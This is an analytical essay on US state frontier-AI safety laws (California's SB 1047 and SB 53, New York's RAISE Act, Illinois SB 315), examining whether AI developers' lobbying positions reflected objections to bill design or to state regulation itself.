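The laws that passed give little support to Sacks's charge. The full set of duties applies to Anthropic and its giant competitors, and Anthropic was not the largest of them. The lawyer who writes Terms.Law, whose practice includes AI companies, expects almost none of his clients ever to face an audit under SB 315. Sacks's claim about a frenzy is also weak. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in the last week before the legislature's deadline, according to KQED. Most of the hundreds of state AI bills in 2025 had nothing to do with frontier safety.

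The charge has more force against Anthropic's newer proposal. The proposal would burden small developers less than California's law does, but it would cover the well-funded laboratory and the mid-sized developer, the companies most likely to become serious rivals. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take about 1.7 per cent of the mid-sized developer's revenue and 0.14 per cent of revenue at a company with the $7 billion annual rate Anthropic reported in October 2025. There is also a good safety reason to cover both companies, since a laboratory with no revenue can still train a dangerous model. The thresholds don't show whether safety or competition motivated Anthropic.

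A subtler version of the charge is that state laws disadvantage Anthropic's large rivals. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices" it already followed, so the law requires little change from Anthropic and more from any large developer that had done less. Anthropic calls this a level playing field, which may be accurate, but it is also a commercial advantage. The Center for American Progress warns instead that preemption could entrench industry power by weakening the states that regulate it.

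### Do transparency laws ask too little?

A company trying to use SB 53 to crush its rivals would have wanted a much harsher law. Each developer writes its own framework, so a developer that keeps its framework vague makes few commitments it could violate. No state official can reject a framework as too weak or block a model's release.

Anthropic endorsed the bill but pointed out several gaps. It shared the worry about the computing threshold, and it wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and regulators to be able to update the rules. By June 2026 it had concluded that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state and local government relations, told WIRED that self-reporting alone was no longer sufficient either.

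The company has acted on this position in Massachusetts. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* describes a proposal that would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. Illinois requires one audit a year. Three checks a year are much more useful than one for models that change as fast as Amodei says they do.

Audits can also be superficial. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, whom Hashim quotes on Anthropic's draft bill, expects self-certified auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. Any audit law has this problem if the audited company chooses and pays the auditor and nobody sets standards, so California's two bills on assessors and auditors are more important than they sound.

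CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law. Supporters can reasonably answer that strengthening a weak law is easier than passing a strong one after a veto, and the Illinois audits are some evidence for this. But the pattern CSIS found also means that the "consensus" OpenAI wants Congress to adopt largely reflects what the developers would tolerate.

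### Public First, Guardrails Alliance and industry money

Two political groups campaign for stronger rules, but they disagree about the industry's role in writing them. Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action in 2025. According to the Wikipedia article *Public First Action*, the group supports transparency at frontier companies, AI safeguards and export controls on advanced chips, and opposes the preemption of state AI laws. Gage adds that the network wants binding rules for frontier developers now and both parties to take responsibility for the issue.

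Much of this matches the views of Anthropic, its best-known donor. Amodei argued in a 2025 statement that selling advanced chips to China threatens American leadership more than a state law covering only the largest companies does. Their stated positions on preemption differ somewhat, because Anthropic would accept preemption in exchange for a strong enough federal law.

Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC, launched in June 2026 with money from tech employees, unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech's $100M war chest* (2026). Blavity names its leaders as the progressive organisers Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix. The group wants strong AI safety regulation and workers' rights, and aims to fight what it sees as attempts by AI billionaires to buy elections, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).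 After the November elections, the group said in a statement Gage quotes that its goal is "to make AI money politically toxic."

Gage describes the belief behind this as the view that the problem is who controls AI, rather than the technology itself. If that is right, a good safety law doesn't solve the problem when the companies it covers helped decide how much it would require of them. This argument should apply to Anthropic's money as much as to Greg Brockman's. In practice, Guardrails Alliance has a narrower focus. Thomas told TechCrunch that it was for people worried about how the "anti-regulation AI tech sector" was trying to manipulate elections, which leaves out companies that fund the pro-regulation side. The group also takes money from people who work in the AI industry, though an engineer's donation is different from a company's $20 million.

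Supporters of state safety laws could cite the CSIS finding as proof of how industry influence affects legislation. But super PACs can't explain the main example, Newsom's veto of SB 1047, which came eleven months before the super PAC Leading the Future existed. The companies that opposed the bill used letters and lobbyists.

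## SB 1047: did developers object to its design or to being regulated?

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 and rewrote it repeatedly before the legislature passed it at the end of August. The most important rewrite came in mid-August, after much of the industry had objected in writing. The objectors' responses to that rewrite are a fairly good test of what they wanted, because removing particular provisions should have softened opposition to those provisions but not opposition to any binding state law.

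### What the bill required

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if training it took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further) would have taken on the duties for the new version if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and cost more than $10 million. Unlike SB 53, the bill had no revenue threshold. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year, but could not have lowered the $100 million minimum.

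The bill required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft and be able to shut it down promptly. The developer also had to write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a safety framework, describing its tests and the conditions under which it would order a shutdown. It would have to publish a redacted copy, and the attorney general could demand the full one.

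Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or $500 million in damage caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or by a model acting with little human supervision in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

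From January 2026, SB 1047 would have required the developer to have an independent auditor check its compliance every year and a senior officer sign a yearly statement about it. The developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Cloud companies would have had to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

The attorney general could sue over any violation and ask a court to order the developer to comply. Fines for breaking the safety rules were available only if the violation had harmed people or property, involved theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model that took $100 million of computing, that comes to $10 million and then $30 million. Illinois's 2026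 law caps fines at $1 million and then $3 million.

### What changed in August

The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill on 15 August with amendments that Wiener had proposed in response to Anthropic and others, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*.

The biggest change was to the fines. If a developer spent $200 million training a model and never wrote a protocol, the attorney general could have sought large penalties straight away under the July text. Under the final text, the attorney general could have gotten a court order telling the developer to write one, but could not have gotten a fine until the failure hurt somebody or was about to.

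The July text had also required tests good enough to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. The final text required "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases. Wiener dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, although the bill kept a Board of Frontier Models and gave some of the division's powers to the Government Operations Agency. He also removed the threat of perjury charges against developers who lied in their filings.

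*California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) reported that the changes left the state with less power over AI laboratories. That is right about the fines and the regulator, but the bill's audit requirement became stricter. A California Assembly committee analysis from June describes audits that would begin in 2028, and the final text moved the start two years earlier.

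### Anthropic's fifteen requests

Anthropic had asked for many of these changes. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, that it "does not support SB 1047 in its current form" but would support the bill if the legislature made every change Anthropic proposed. If the legislature made only some of them, Anthropic "may or may not" support it.

Anthropic mainly proposed replacing enforcement before any harm with deterrence. Each developer would have to publish a protocol but could decide what went into it. The state could step in before a catastrophe only if a developer had no protocol, didn't follow it, lied about it or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a court would consider whether a poor protocol had contributed, and the developer could share the liability even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that the maker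 of a terrorist's laptop can't stop an attack, but a developer can train its model to refuse to help with one.

The letter lists six main changes and nine that it calls minor.

| Anthropic's request in July | Final bill | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm occurs | Fines limited, but court orders available for any violation | Partly |
| Count the protocol's quality in judging "reasonable care" | Included | Yes |
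| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but another agency got some of its powers | Partly |
| Drop rules on uniform pricing of computing power and models | Dropped | Yes |
| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | Kept | No |
| Protect whistleblowers only over false statements and breaches of the protocol | Broader protection kept | No |
| Demand less exact and reproducible tests | Test records must still let outsiders replicate the tests | No |
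| Allow outside testing before the developer finishes its own | Evaluation exempted | Yes |
| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Removed | Yes |
| Exclude military use and drop the catch-all category of harm | Catch-all kept, no military exclusion | No |
| Publish a protocol instead of filing documents with the state | Published, but the attorney general also gets documents | Partly |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Contractors kept in | No |
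| Cover fine-tuned models only above $10 million or 10 per cent of the original cost, whichever is greater | $10 million, with no percentage test | Partly |
| Replace deletion of a model, as a remedy, with secure storage | Deletion no longer named, secure storage not added | Partly |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | 72 hours | No |

By this count, Wiener met four requests fully and five partly, and refused six. Anthropic got more of what it asked for on the major requests about enforcement and liability than on the minor ones. It described the new text as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill".

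On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom about SB 1047 that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs". Amodei, who signed the letter, added that the company was not certain of this. He still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm occurred, and that badly designed audits could miss the core safety questions. He did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. Anthropic's position changed when the bill's text changed, even though Wiener had refused six of its requests, as would be expected if the company objected to the bill's design rather than to being regulated.

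The critics who thought Anthropic had weakened the bill were also right. Penalties imposed only after a catastrophe have the same weakness as a16z's proposal to punish only misuse, and liability deters less than it should when no developer could pay for the full damage. Anthropic had an honest reason for caution, since it had found many ambiguities when it first applied its own framework to a product launch. But several of its requests, such as the longer deadline for incident reports and the narrower protection for whistleblowers, would also have eased its own obligations. Two others would have removed rules for cloud providers such as Amazon and Google, both major investors in Anthropic.

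### OpenAI wanted Congress to write the rules

In a letter sent the same day as Anthropic's second one, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Wiener that the company opposed the bill because Congress and federal agencies should regulate frontier models, "rather than a patchwork of state laws". OpenAI (2024) argued mainly that weapons risks need the expertise of federal agencies and that a state law could drive engineers and companies out of California.

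Wiener replied that Kwon's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is slightly unfair, because Kwon did mention the protocols, the Board of Frontier Models and the attorney general's role. But he objected to a state running them, and he proposed no edits. He also didn't discuss whether the amendments the committee had passed six days earlier had improved the bill.

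Kwon quoted a warning from Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, that companies might stop releasing models in California. Her letter was dated 7 August, before the amendments. On 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had made the bill clearer and more flexible, though they still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct". OpenAI could also have acknowledged these improvements while still objecting to the bill.

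A company that objects only to state regulation should be able to name the federal rules it would accept. Kwon listed three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. He said they would give the new US AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, widen access to research computing, and strengthen the AI workforce. None of those purposes involves duties for frontier developers. OpenAI also supported President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report large training runs and safety test results, so it didn't oppose every binding federal rule. But nothing in the letter would have replaced SB 1047's audits or its ban on unreasonably risky releases.

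Kwon thought states should make laws on subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Those laws mostly affect companies that use AI or build products on it. OpenAI was therefore willing to let states regulate AI, but not the development of frontier models.

### Meta, Google and open models

Meta's objections were more specific. In June 2024 its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to Wiener that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

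Meta let anyone download its Llama models, and it can neither monitor downloaded copies nor take them back. The final bill only required developers to be able to shut down copies they controlled, and it treated anyone who spent enough on fine-tuning a model as the developer of the new version. But Meta would still have had to take reasonable care over cheaper modifications that strangers made to Llama. Its lack of control over downloaded copies was a real objection to the bill's design, and the amendments only partly addressed it. Wiener had little room to go further, because downloadable models are the hardest kind to make safe after release.

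According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, but by 2026 the best open models were still Chinese.

Google claimed in a letter quoted by The Markup that the bill would make California one of the "least favorable jurisdictions" in the world for building and releasing AI. Meta made a similar complaint, according to a Reuters story on ThePrint. The Markup published its article on 12 August, so both companies wrote before the amendments, and their letters are not evidence of whether the new text satisfied them.

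Wiener thought the companies were inconsistent. He told reporters that the chief executives of Meta, Google and OpenAI "have volunteered to testing and that's what this bill asks them to do", according to the NZ Herald. He had a point about the tests, but the bill would also have made developers liable for the results, and a company can sincerely favour testing while objecting to the liability.

### Trade groups and investors

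Wiener addressed several of the trade groups' and investors' complaints, with little visible effect on their positions. The startup incubator Y Combinator circulated a letter, signed by more than 130 founders, warning that developers could go "to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The Markup traced this claim to the bill's perjury clause, but the letter was wrong because the clause applied to developers who lied about a model's design or testing. The tech industry group Chamber of Progress more accurately noted in its list of objections, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, that perjury carries up to four years in prison. The August amendments removed the clause, but neither organization is on record as dropping its opposition.

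In May, SIIA (2024), a software trade association, joined other groups in objecting that developers would have to determine that a model was safe before training it. The final bill dropped that requirement. On 23 August, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) nevertheless told legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. Two weeks later, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill and complained of "unrealistic guarantees", although the bill now required only reasonable care. Its complaints about shutdowns and customer checks were still accurate, since Wiener had kept both requirements.

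Wiener could not have met other objections by amending the bill. NetChoice (2024) called the harms "entirely theoretical" and wanted laws against misuse instead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) thought the requirements premature and likely to duplicate federal efforts. A group that holds either view will oppose any state law on frontier development, however carefully drafted. Google and Meta help fund NetChoice, but its letter doesn't show what either company thought of the amended bill.

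Fortune (2024) also lists a16z among the critics. Some of the bill's supporters turned out to have links to effective altruism, a movement that worries about AI causing human extinction. Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, dismissed them as "EA just doing EA things."

Public filings don't show how much companies spent lobbying on SB 1047. California's quarterly reports don't break down spending by bill, so a company's total is only an upper limit, and a large company may have lobbied on dozens of other bills in the same quarter.

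### Support from Musk and from laboratory employees

Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, posted on X on 26 August that it was a tough call but California should probably pass the bill, which would bind xAI once it trained a large enough model. He was also connected to the bill's supporters through Dan Hendrycks, an xAI adviser whom Fortune identifies as the head of the Center for AI Safety. A California State Senate press release lists the centre's Action Fund as a co-sponsor of SB 1047. Musk's post was much less detailed than the letters from Anthropic and OpenAI, and it proposed no changes to the text.

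On 9 September, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI wrote to Newsom in support of the bill, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. They were a small fraction of the people who had worked at those companies, and probably more worried than most, but they knew how the laboratories operated and supported the bill even though several of their employers opposed it.

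Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, also supported the bill. He told the news site CalMatters, in a report published by The Markup, that in 2022 Microsoft had deployed an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval, in violation of safety procedures. He believed that under SB 1047 either this would not have happened or an employee would have reported it promptly. In their lengthy letters, Meta, Microsoft and Google barely mentioned the whistleblower protections that such an employee would have relied on.

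### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting.

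Newsom's message does include the developers' economic argument. He mentioned that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". His demand for rules based on evidence also resembles Meta's complaint about missing standards.

But Newsom rejected OpenAI's central argument. He wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, and he disagreed with those who thought the state had no role in national security risks from AI. He agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. Newsom didn't mention open models, perjury or the cost to startups.

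Newsom's veto message is closest in wording to the letter from Anthropic, the developer that had come nearest to supporting the bill. Amodei had told Newsom that "strategies for mitigating risk are in a state of rapid evolution" and recommended very adaptable regulation. Newsom wrote that strategies for addressing catastrophic risk "are rapidly evolving" and that "adaptability is critical". He may not have taken the point from Amodei, since many people in the debate were making it, but the similarity suggests that a letter setting out both the pros and cons of a bill can be useful to a governor who wants to veto it.

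Newsom's main objection to SB 1047, that it missed smaller models, is hard to reconcile with what he did later. That objection called for a broader law, which none of the major developers had asked for. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and spares smaller companies most of its duties. His argument about adaptability was better, because SB 1047's $100 million minimum would have excluded cheaper models however dangerous they became. His worry about strict and untested requirements probably mattered more than the bill's scope. Even that worry weakened with time, and in September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend ways to require outside evaluations and a kill switch, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026).

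### What would settle the question

Private drafts would be the best evidence of whether developers objected to the bill's design or to being regulated. Kwon thanked Wiener's staff for "engagement with us over the last several months". If OpenAI used those months to suggest specific edits, it cared more about the design than its letter implies. If it only repeated that Congress should act, Wiener could not have won its support. The same test applies to Google and Meta, and their requests after 15 August would show whether the amendments had made any difference to them.

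Without those drafts, the next best evidence is how each company responded to SB 53, which lacked the provisions it had complained about. SB 53 requires no shutdown capability, outside audit or identity checks on cloud customers, and it doesn't forbid the release of a risky model, but it still puts a state in charge of frontier safety. A company that had disliked only the design of SB 1047 should have found SB 53 much easier to accept, while one that wanted no state regulation of frontier models should have fought it just as hard. A change of position in 2025 could have other causes, such as new public pressure or Congress's failure to act, so opposition to SB 53 would be stronger evidence about a company's motives in 2024 than support would be.

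## SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315: what developers did when the bills asked for less

The laws that California, New York and Illinois passed after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 rely mainly on disclosure. The table shows New York's law as amended in March 2026.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the full duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
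| Main duties | Safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports, statement of ownership | Safety framework, risk reporting, incident reports, whistleblower protection, audits |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Required |
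| Independent audits | None | None | Yearly, from January 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

California, like New York, can fine only large developers. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a smaller frontier developer that misses a deadline for reporting an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty.

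### SB 53 grew before it shrank

Wiener's first version of SB 53, in early 2025, protected whistleblowers at companies that had spent at least $100 million on computing to train a model. It also planned a public computing cluster for researchers. An early committee analysis in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) lists no opponents. The Senate passed the bill 37–0.

Newsom's group of experts reported in June, and Wiener then amended SB 53 to require published safety protocols, incident reports and, from 2030, yearly independent audits. The industry objected. By late August, Wiener was negotiating with the bill's opponents in the tech industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025).

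The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists thirteen ways the bill then became narrower "to address opposition concerns". The changes removed the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and ended whistleblower protection for contractors. Developers would send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models they used only internally, instead of publishing the assessments. The attorney general could no longer change which developers the law covered. Eight senators still voted against the final version, which passed with 29 votes on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

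The lack of early opposition suggests that the industry as a whole could accept some state rules for frontier developers. This evidence isn't conclusive, because lobbyists often ignore a bill until it looks likely to hurt their clients.

### Anthropic got nearly everything Wiener had refused it

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the last amendments. KQED called it the first large AI company to back the bill. Anthropic is the only frontier developer on the Assembly committee's list of registered supporters. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI are not listed as supporters or opponents.

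SB 53 suited Anthropic well. A year earlier, Wiener had refused six of the company's fifteen requests for changes to SB 1047. SB 53 met or very nearly met five of those six requests and partly met the other.

| Request that Wiener refused in 2024 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|
| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | No such checks |
| Demand less exact and reproducible tests | Developers describe their own approach to testing |
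| Exclude military use and drop the catch-all category of harm | Lawful federal activity excluded, no catch-all |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Contractors left out |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | 15 days |
| Protect whistleblowers only over false statements and breaches of the protocol | Covers only staff who handle safety risks, but they may also report serious dangers |

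Anthropic told the legislature in 2024 what would win its support, and it later backed a bill that came close to those terms. This is good evidence that its objections to SB 1047 were sincere, because a company that was only looking for excuses would probably have found new ones.

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is weaker evidence that it wanted stricter regulation than it already imposed on itself. The company already published a safety framework and detailed reports on its models, and the audit requirement, probably the most intrusive duty remaining in the bill, was removed before it endorsed. Audits were not among the three things Anthropic said it hoped lawmakers would build on later. Its letter to the committee contrasted SB 53 with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". That was a harsh description of the previous year's bill, which Amodei had told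 Newsom was probably worth its costs and which, in its final version, let developers write their own protocols.

### OpenAI asked for another way to comply

OpenAI wrote to Newsom on 11 August 2025, while Wiener was still negotiating. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) did not name SB 53. He asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if the developer signed a parallel set of rules, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI, or entered into a safety agreement with a federal agency.

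OpenAI would have qualified almost immediately. It had announced the week before that it would sign the European code, and it had committed to letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate its models for capabilities relevant to national security.

The European half of the proposal was fairly reasonable. Lehane wrote that the code's requirements were similar to many that California was considering, and writing the same report twice does not improve safety. The federal half was much weaker, because a company can agree to let an agency test its models without promising to publish a safety framework or protect whistleblowers.

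Suppose a large developer has a testing agreement with CAISI. It releases a new model without publishing a summary of its risk assessments, then waits two months to report a serious incident. Under SB 53 as Newsom signed it, the developer would have violated two requirements and could be fined up to $2 million. California would have considered the developer compliant under OpenAI's proposal because it had signed the agreement.

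Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small nonprofit that co-sponsored SB 53, described the letter as an attempt to "gut the bill". He was right about its federal proposal. The final law applies OpenAI's idea only to incident reports. A developer that chooses to report incidents under a federal rule must still publish its framework and risk summaries, and violating the federal rule also violates California law.

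When OpenAI (2025) published the letter the next day, it emphasised the burden on startups and asked California to exempt smaller developers from duplicative rules. Wiener partly met this request in September by raising the revenue threshold for the full duties. The change did not reduce OpenAI's own duties, because its revenue was far above the new threshold.

Although the bill had changed a great deal since 2024, OpenAI still wanted federal or international rules to replace state ones. This suggests that its main objection to SB 1047 was to state control of frontier safety, as Kwon had written at the time. It did object more quietly in 2025. OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) had "OPPOSE" in its subject line, while the letter to Newsom effectively asked for an amendment without calling it one.

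### Meta, Google and their trade associations

Meta was milder about SB 53 than it had been about SB 1047. Before Newsom signed SB 53, a spokesman said that the company supported balanced regulation and that the bill was "a step in that direction", though it could be better, according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*. After the signing, Meta called the law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Meta's most specific complaint in 2024 had been that the makers of downloadable models couldn't meet some of SB 1047's duties. SB 53 doesn't make developers responsible for what other people do to downloaded copies of their models, so Meta's softer tone is consistent with that complaint.

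Google's position is harder to judge because the company registered none but belonged to Chamber of Progress, which opposed the bill outright. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) lists Google, Apple, Amazon and a16z among that group's members. Membership doesn't prove that Google or Amazon wanted the bill to fail, and Amazon had invested heavily in the bill's main corporate supporter.

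Three other associations, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, opposed SB 53 unless Wiener amended it further. Their joint letter made five main complaints:

- The law should cover any model capable of catastrophic harm, whatever the size of its developer. They gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small company with an influential model.
- Developers should not be responsible for models that unrelated companies had substantially modified.
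- Quarterly summaries of internal risks were unnecessary and might attract hackers or foreign spies.
- Existing law already protected whistleblowers, so AI companies did not need special rules.
- A $1 million fine was excessive for a paperwork error, and companies should get at least 60 days to correct violations.

The associations' first complaint was that Wiener had spared most small companies the heavier duties. But OpenAI had asked the state to spare small developers, and a16z had long argued that safety laws would crush startups. Meeting the complaint would have put more duties on the startups that the industry said it wanted to protect. Still, the associations' concern about risk was reasonable, and Newsom's experts had also warned against thresholds based on company size.

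The complaint about fines was overstated, since $1 million is the maximum and the amount depends on how serious the violation is. The request for time to correct mistakes was ordinary, and Wiener could have granted it without changing much else.

The California Chamber of Commerce told legislators in 2024 that no amount of fine-tuning could fix SB 1047. A year later, it thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" to SB 53 and told him what else to change. This is some evidence that its opposition to SB 1047 depended on the bill's design. CCIA's response was less encouraging, because it and Chamber of Progress both urged Newsom to veto SB 53 after the legislature passed it, according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*.

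The investor a16z also criticized SB 53. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, said the bill had "some thoughtful provisions" for startups but made the mistake of regulating how companies develop AI, according to Lima-Strong. That objection would apply to any frontier safety law. McCune added that recent talks with Congress about a federal standard were encouraging.

Companies also had less reason to fight SB 53 in Sacramento if they expected Congress to override it. Bloomberg Government reported in August 2025 that OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI.

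### Did OpenAI support SB 53?

In September 2026 Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Press reports describe SB 53 as a law that OpenAI fought. The dated documents are more consistent than either version suggests:

- **11 August 2025:** OpenAI asks Newsom to let federal or European commitments count as compliance with state rules.
- **11 September 2025:** The Assembly committee publishes its lists of supporters and opponents. OpenAI is on neither.
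- **30 September 2025:** Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI did not endorse the bill, but is pleased that the new law creates a "path toward harmonization with the federal government".
- **By 10 October 2025:** Lehane writes on LinkedIn that OpenAI "worked to improve SB 53" and prefers a single federal approach.
- **10 October 2025:** Kwon writes on X that "we did not oppose SB53" and that OpenAI had provided comments on harmonising it with other standards.
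- **3 June 2026:** OpenAI publishes a policy agenda that supports states' efforts to align around SB 53 and the other two laws.
- **24 August 2026:** Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53.

Kwon's statement is accurate if opposing a bill means registering against it. But it is misleading about OpenAI's position, because OpenAI asked for a change that would have excused it from most of the bill. GovTech overstates the companies' opposition by ranking OpenAI and Meta among the bill's "largest and most vocal opponents". Neither company registered as an opponent, and Meta had publicly called the bill a step towards balanced regulation.

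Lehane's "has supported" is true of 2026, but a reader would naturally take it to mean that OpenAI backed SB 53 while the legislature was considering it, which OpenAI did not do. In the same article, he admits that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four new California bills it was now backing. He could have made the same admission about SB 53 but did not.

His claim that OpenAI worked to improve the bill is harder to dismiss. The narrow federal route in the final law resembles a small part of what he had asked for a month earlier and may have started with his letter. It improves the law for companies by sparing them duplicate reports, and the public loses little as long as the federal rule is as strict.

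### The subpoenas

In the same month that OpenAI wrote to Newsom, it subpoenaed Encode, and Calvin personally, as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk over OpenAI's plan to restructure. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 to tell the full story because he didn't want a quarrel with OpenAI to distract from the bill.

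Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He said Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it. Encode objected to the demands and handed over nothing, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied.

Kwon answered that a group that joins a lawsuit should expect a subpoena, and that Encode had not fully disclosed its funders. OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was backing Encode. Kwon said OpenAI's outside lawyers had used their usual delivery service, which had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. He also published the list of documents OpenAI had requested.

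Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, which is very hostile to OpenAI, reproduces the list of nine requests. Six concern Musk, his associates or attempts to buy OpenAI. The other three are broader, covering all of Encode's sources of funding, everything Encode had about OpenAI's governance, and, in request 7, all documents and communications "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". Request 7 mentions Musk only as an example of what it includes.

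Kwon said that requests for "all" documents are standard and that lawyers then negotiate them down, which is often true in American lawsuits. But the eighth request, about an open letter that criticised OpenAI, asks only for documents on Musk's involvement in the letter. OpenAI's lawyers could have limited the SB 53 request in the same way but did not. If Encode, a co-sponsor of SB 53, had complied, OpenAI would have received Encode's private discussions of a bill that OpenAI was trying to change.

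None of this proves that anyone at OpenAI meant to influence the bill, because a lawyer working on the Musk case could have written an overbroad request without consulting the company's lobbyists. OpenAI got no documents from Encode, and the bill passed. The company could still have withdrawn the request once its scope became public, but Kwon defended it. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great".

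Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, received a similar subpoena at his home in Oklahoma. His group is on the committee's list of SB 53's supporters, but his subpoena didn't mention the bill. It sought information on funding and on OpenAI's restructuring, which the group had campaigned against. Johnston's case supports the complaint that OpenAI targeted its critics, but it isn't evidence about SB 53.

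### New York moved towards California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53, and the original version was considerably tougher. The California Assembly committee compared the two bills that September. The New York bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the amounts in the current law. It protected whistleblowers, including contractors, with a separate fine of $10,000 per violation. It also barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the kind of rule developers had fought in SB 1047.

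Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in late 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The March 2026 amendments removed the release ban and the whistleblower section, and adopted California's revenue threshold and most of its definitions.

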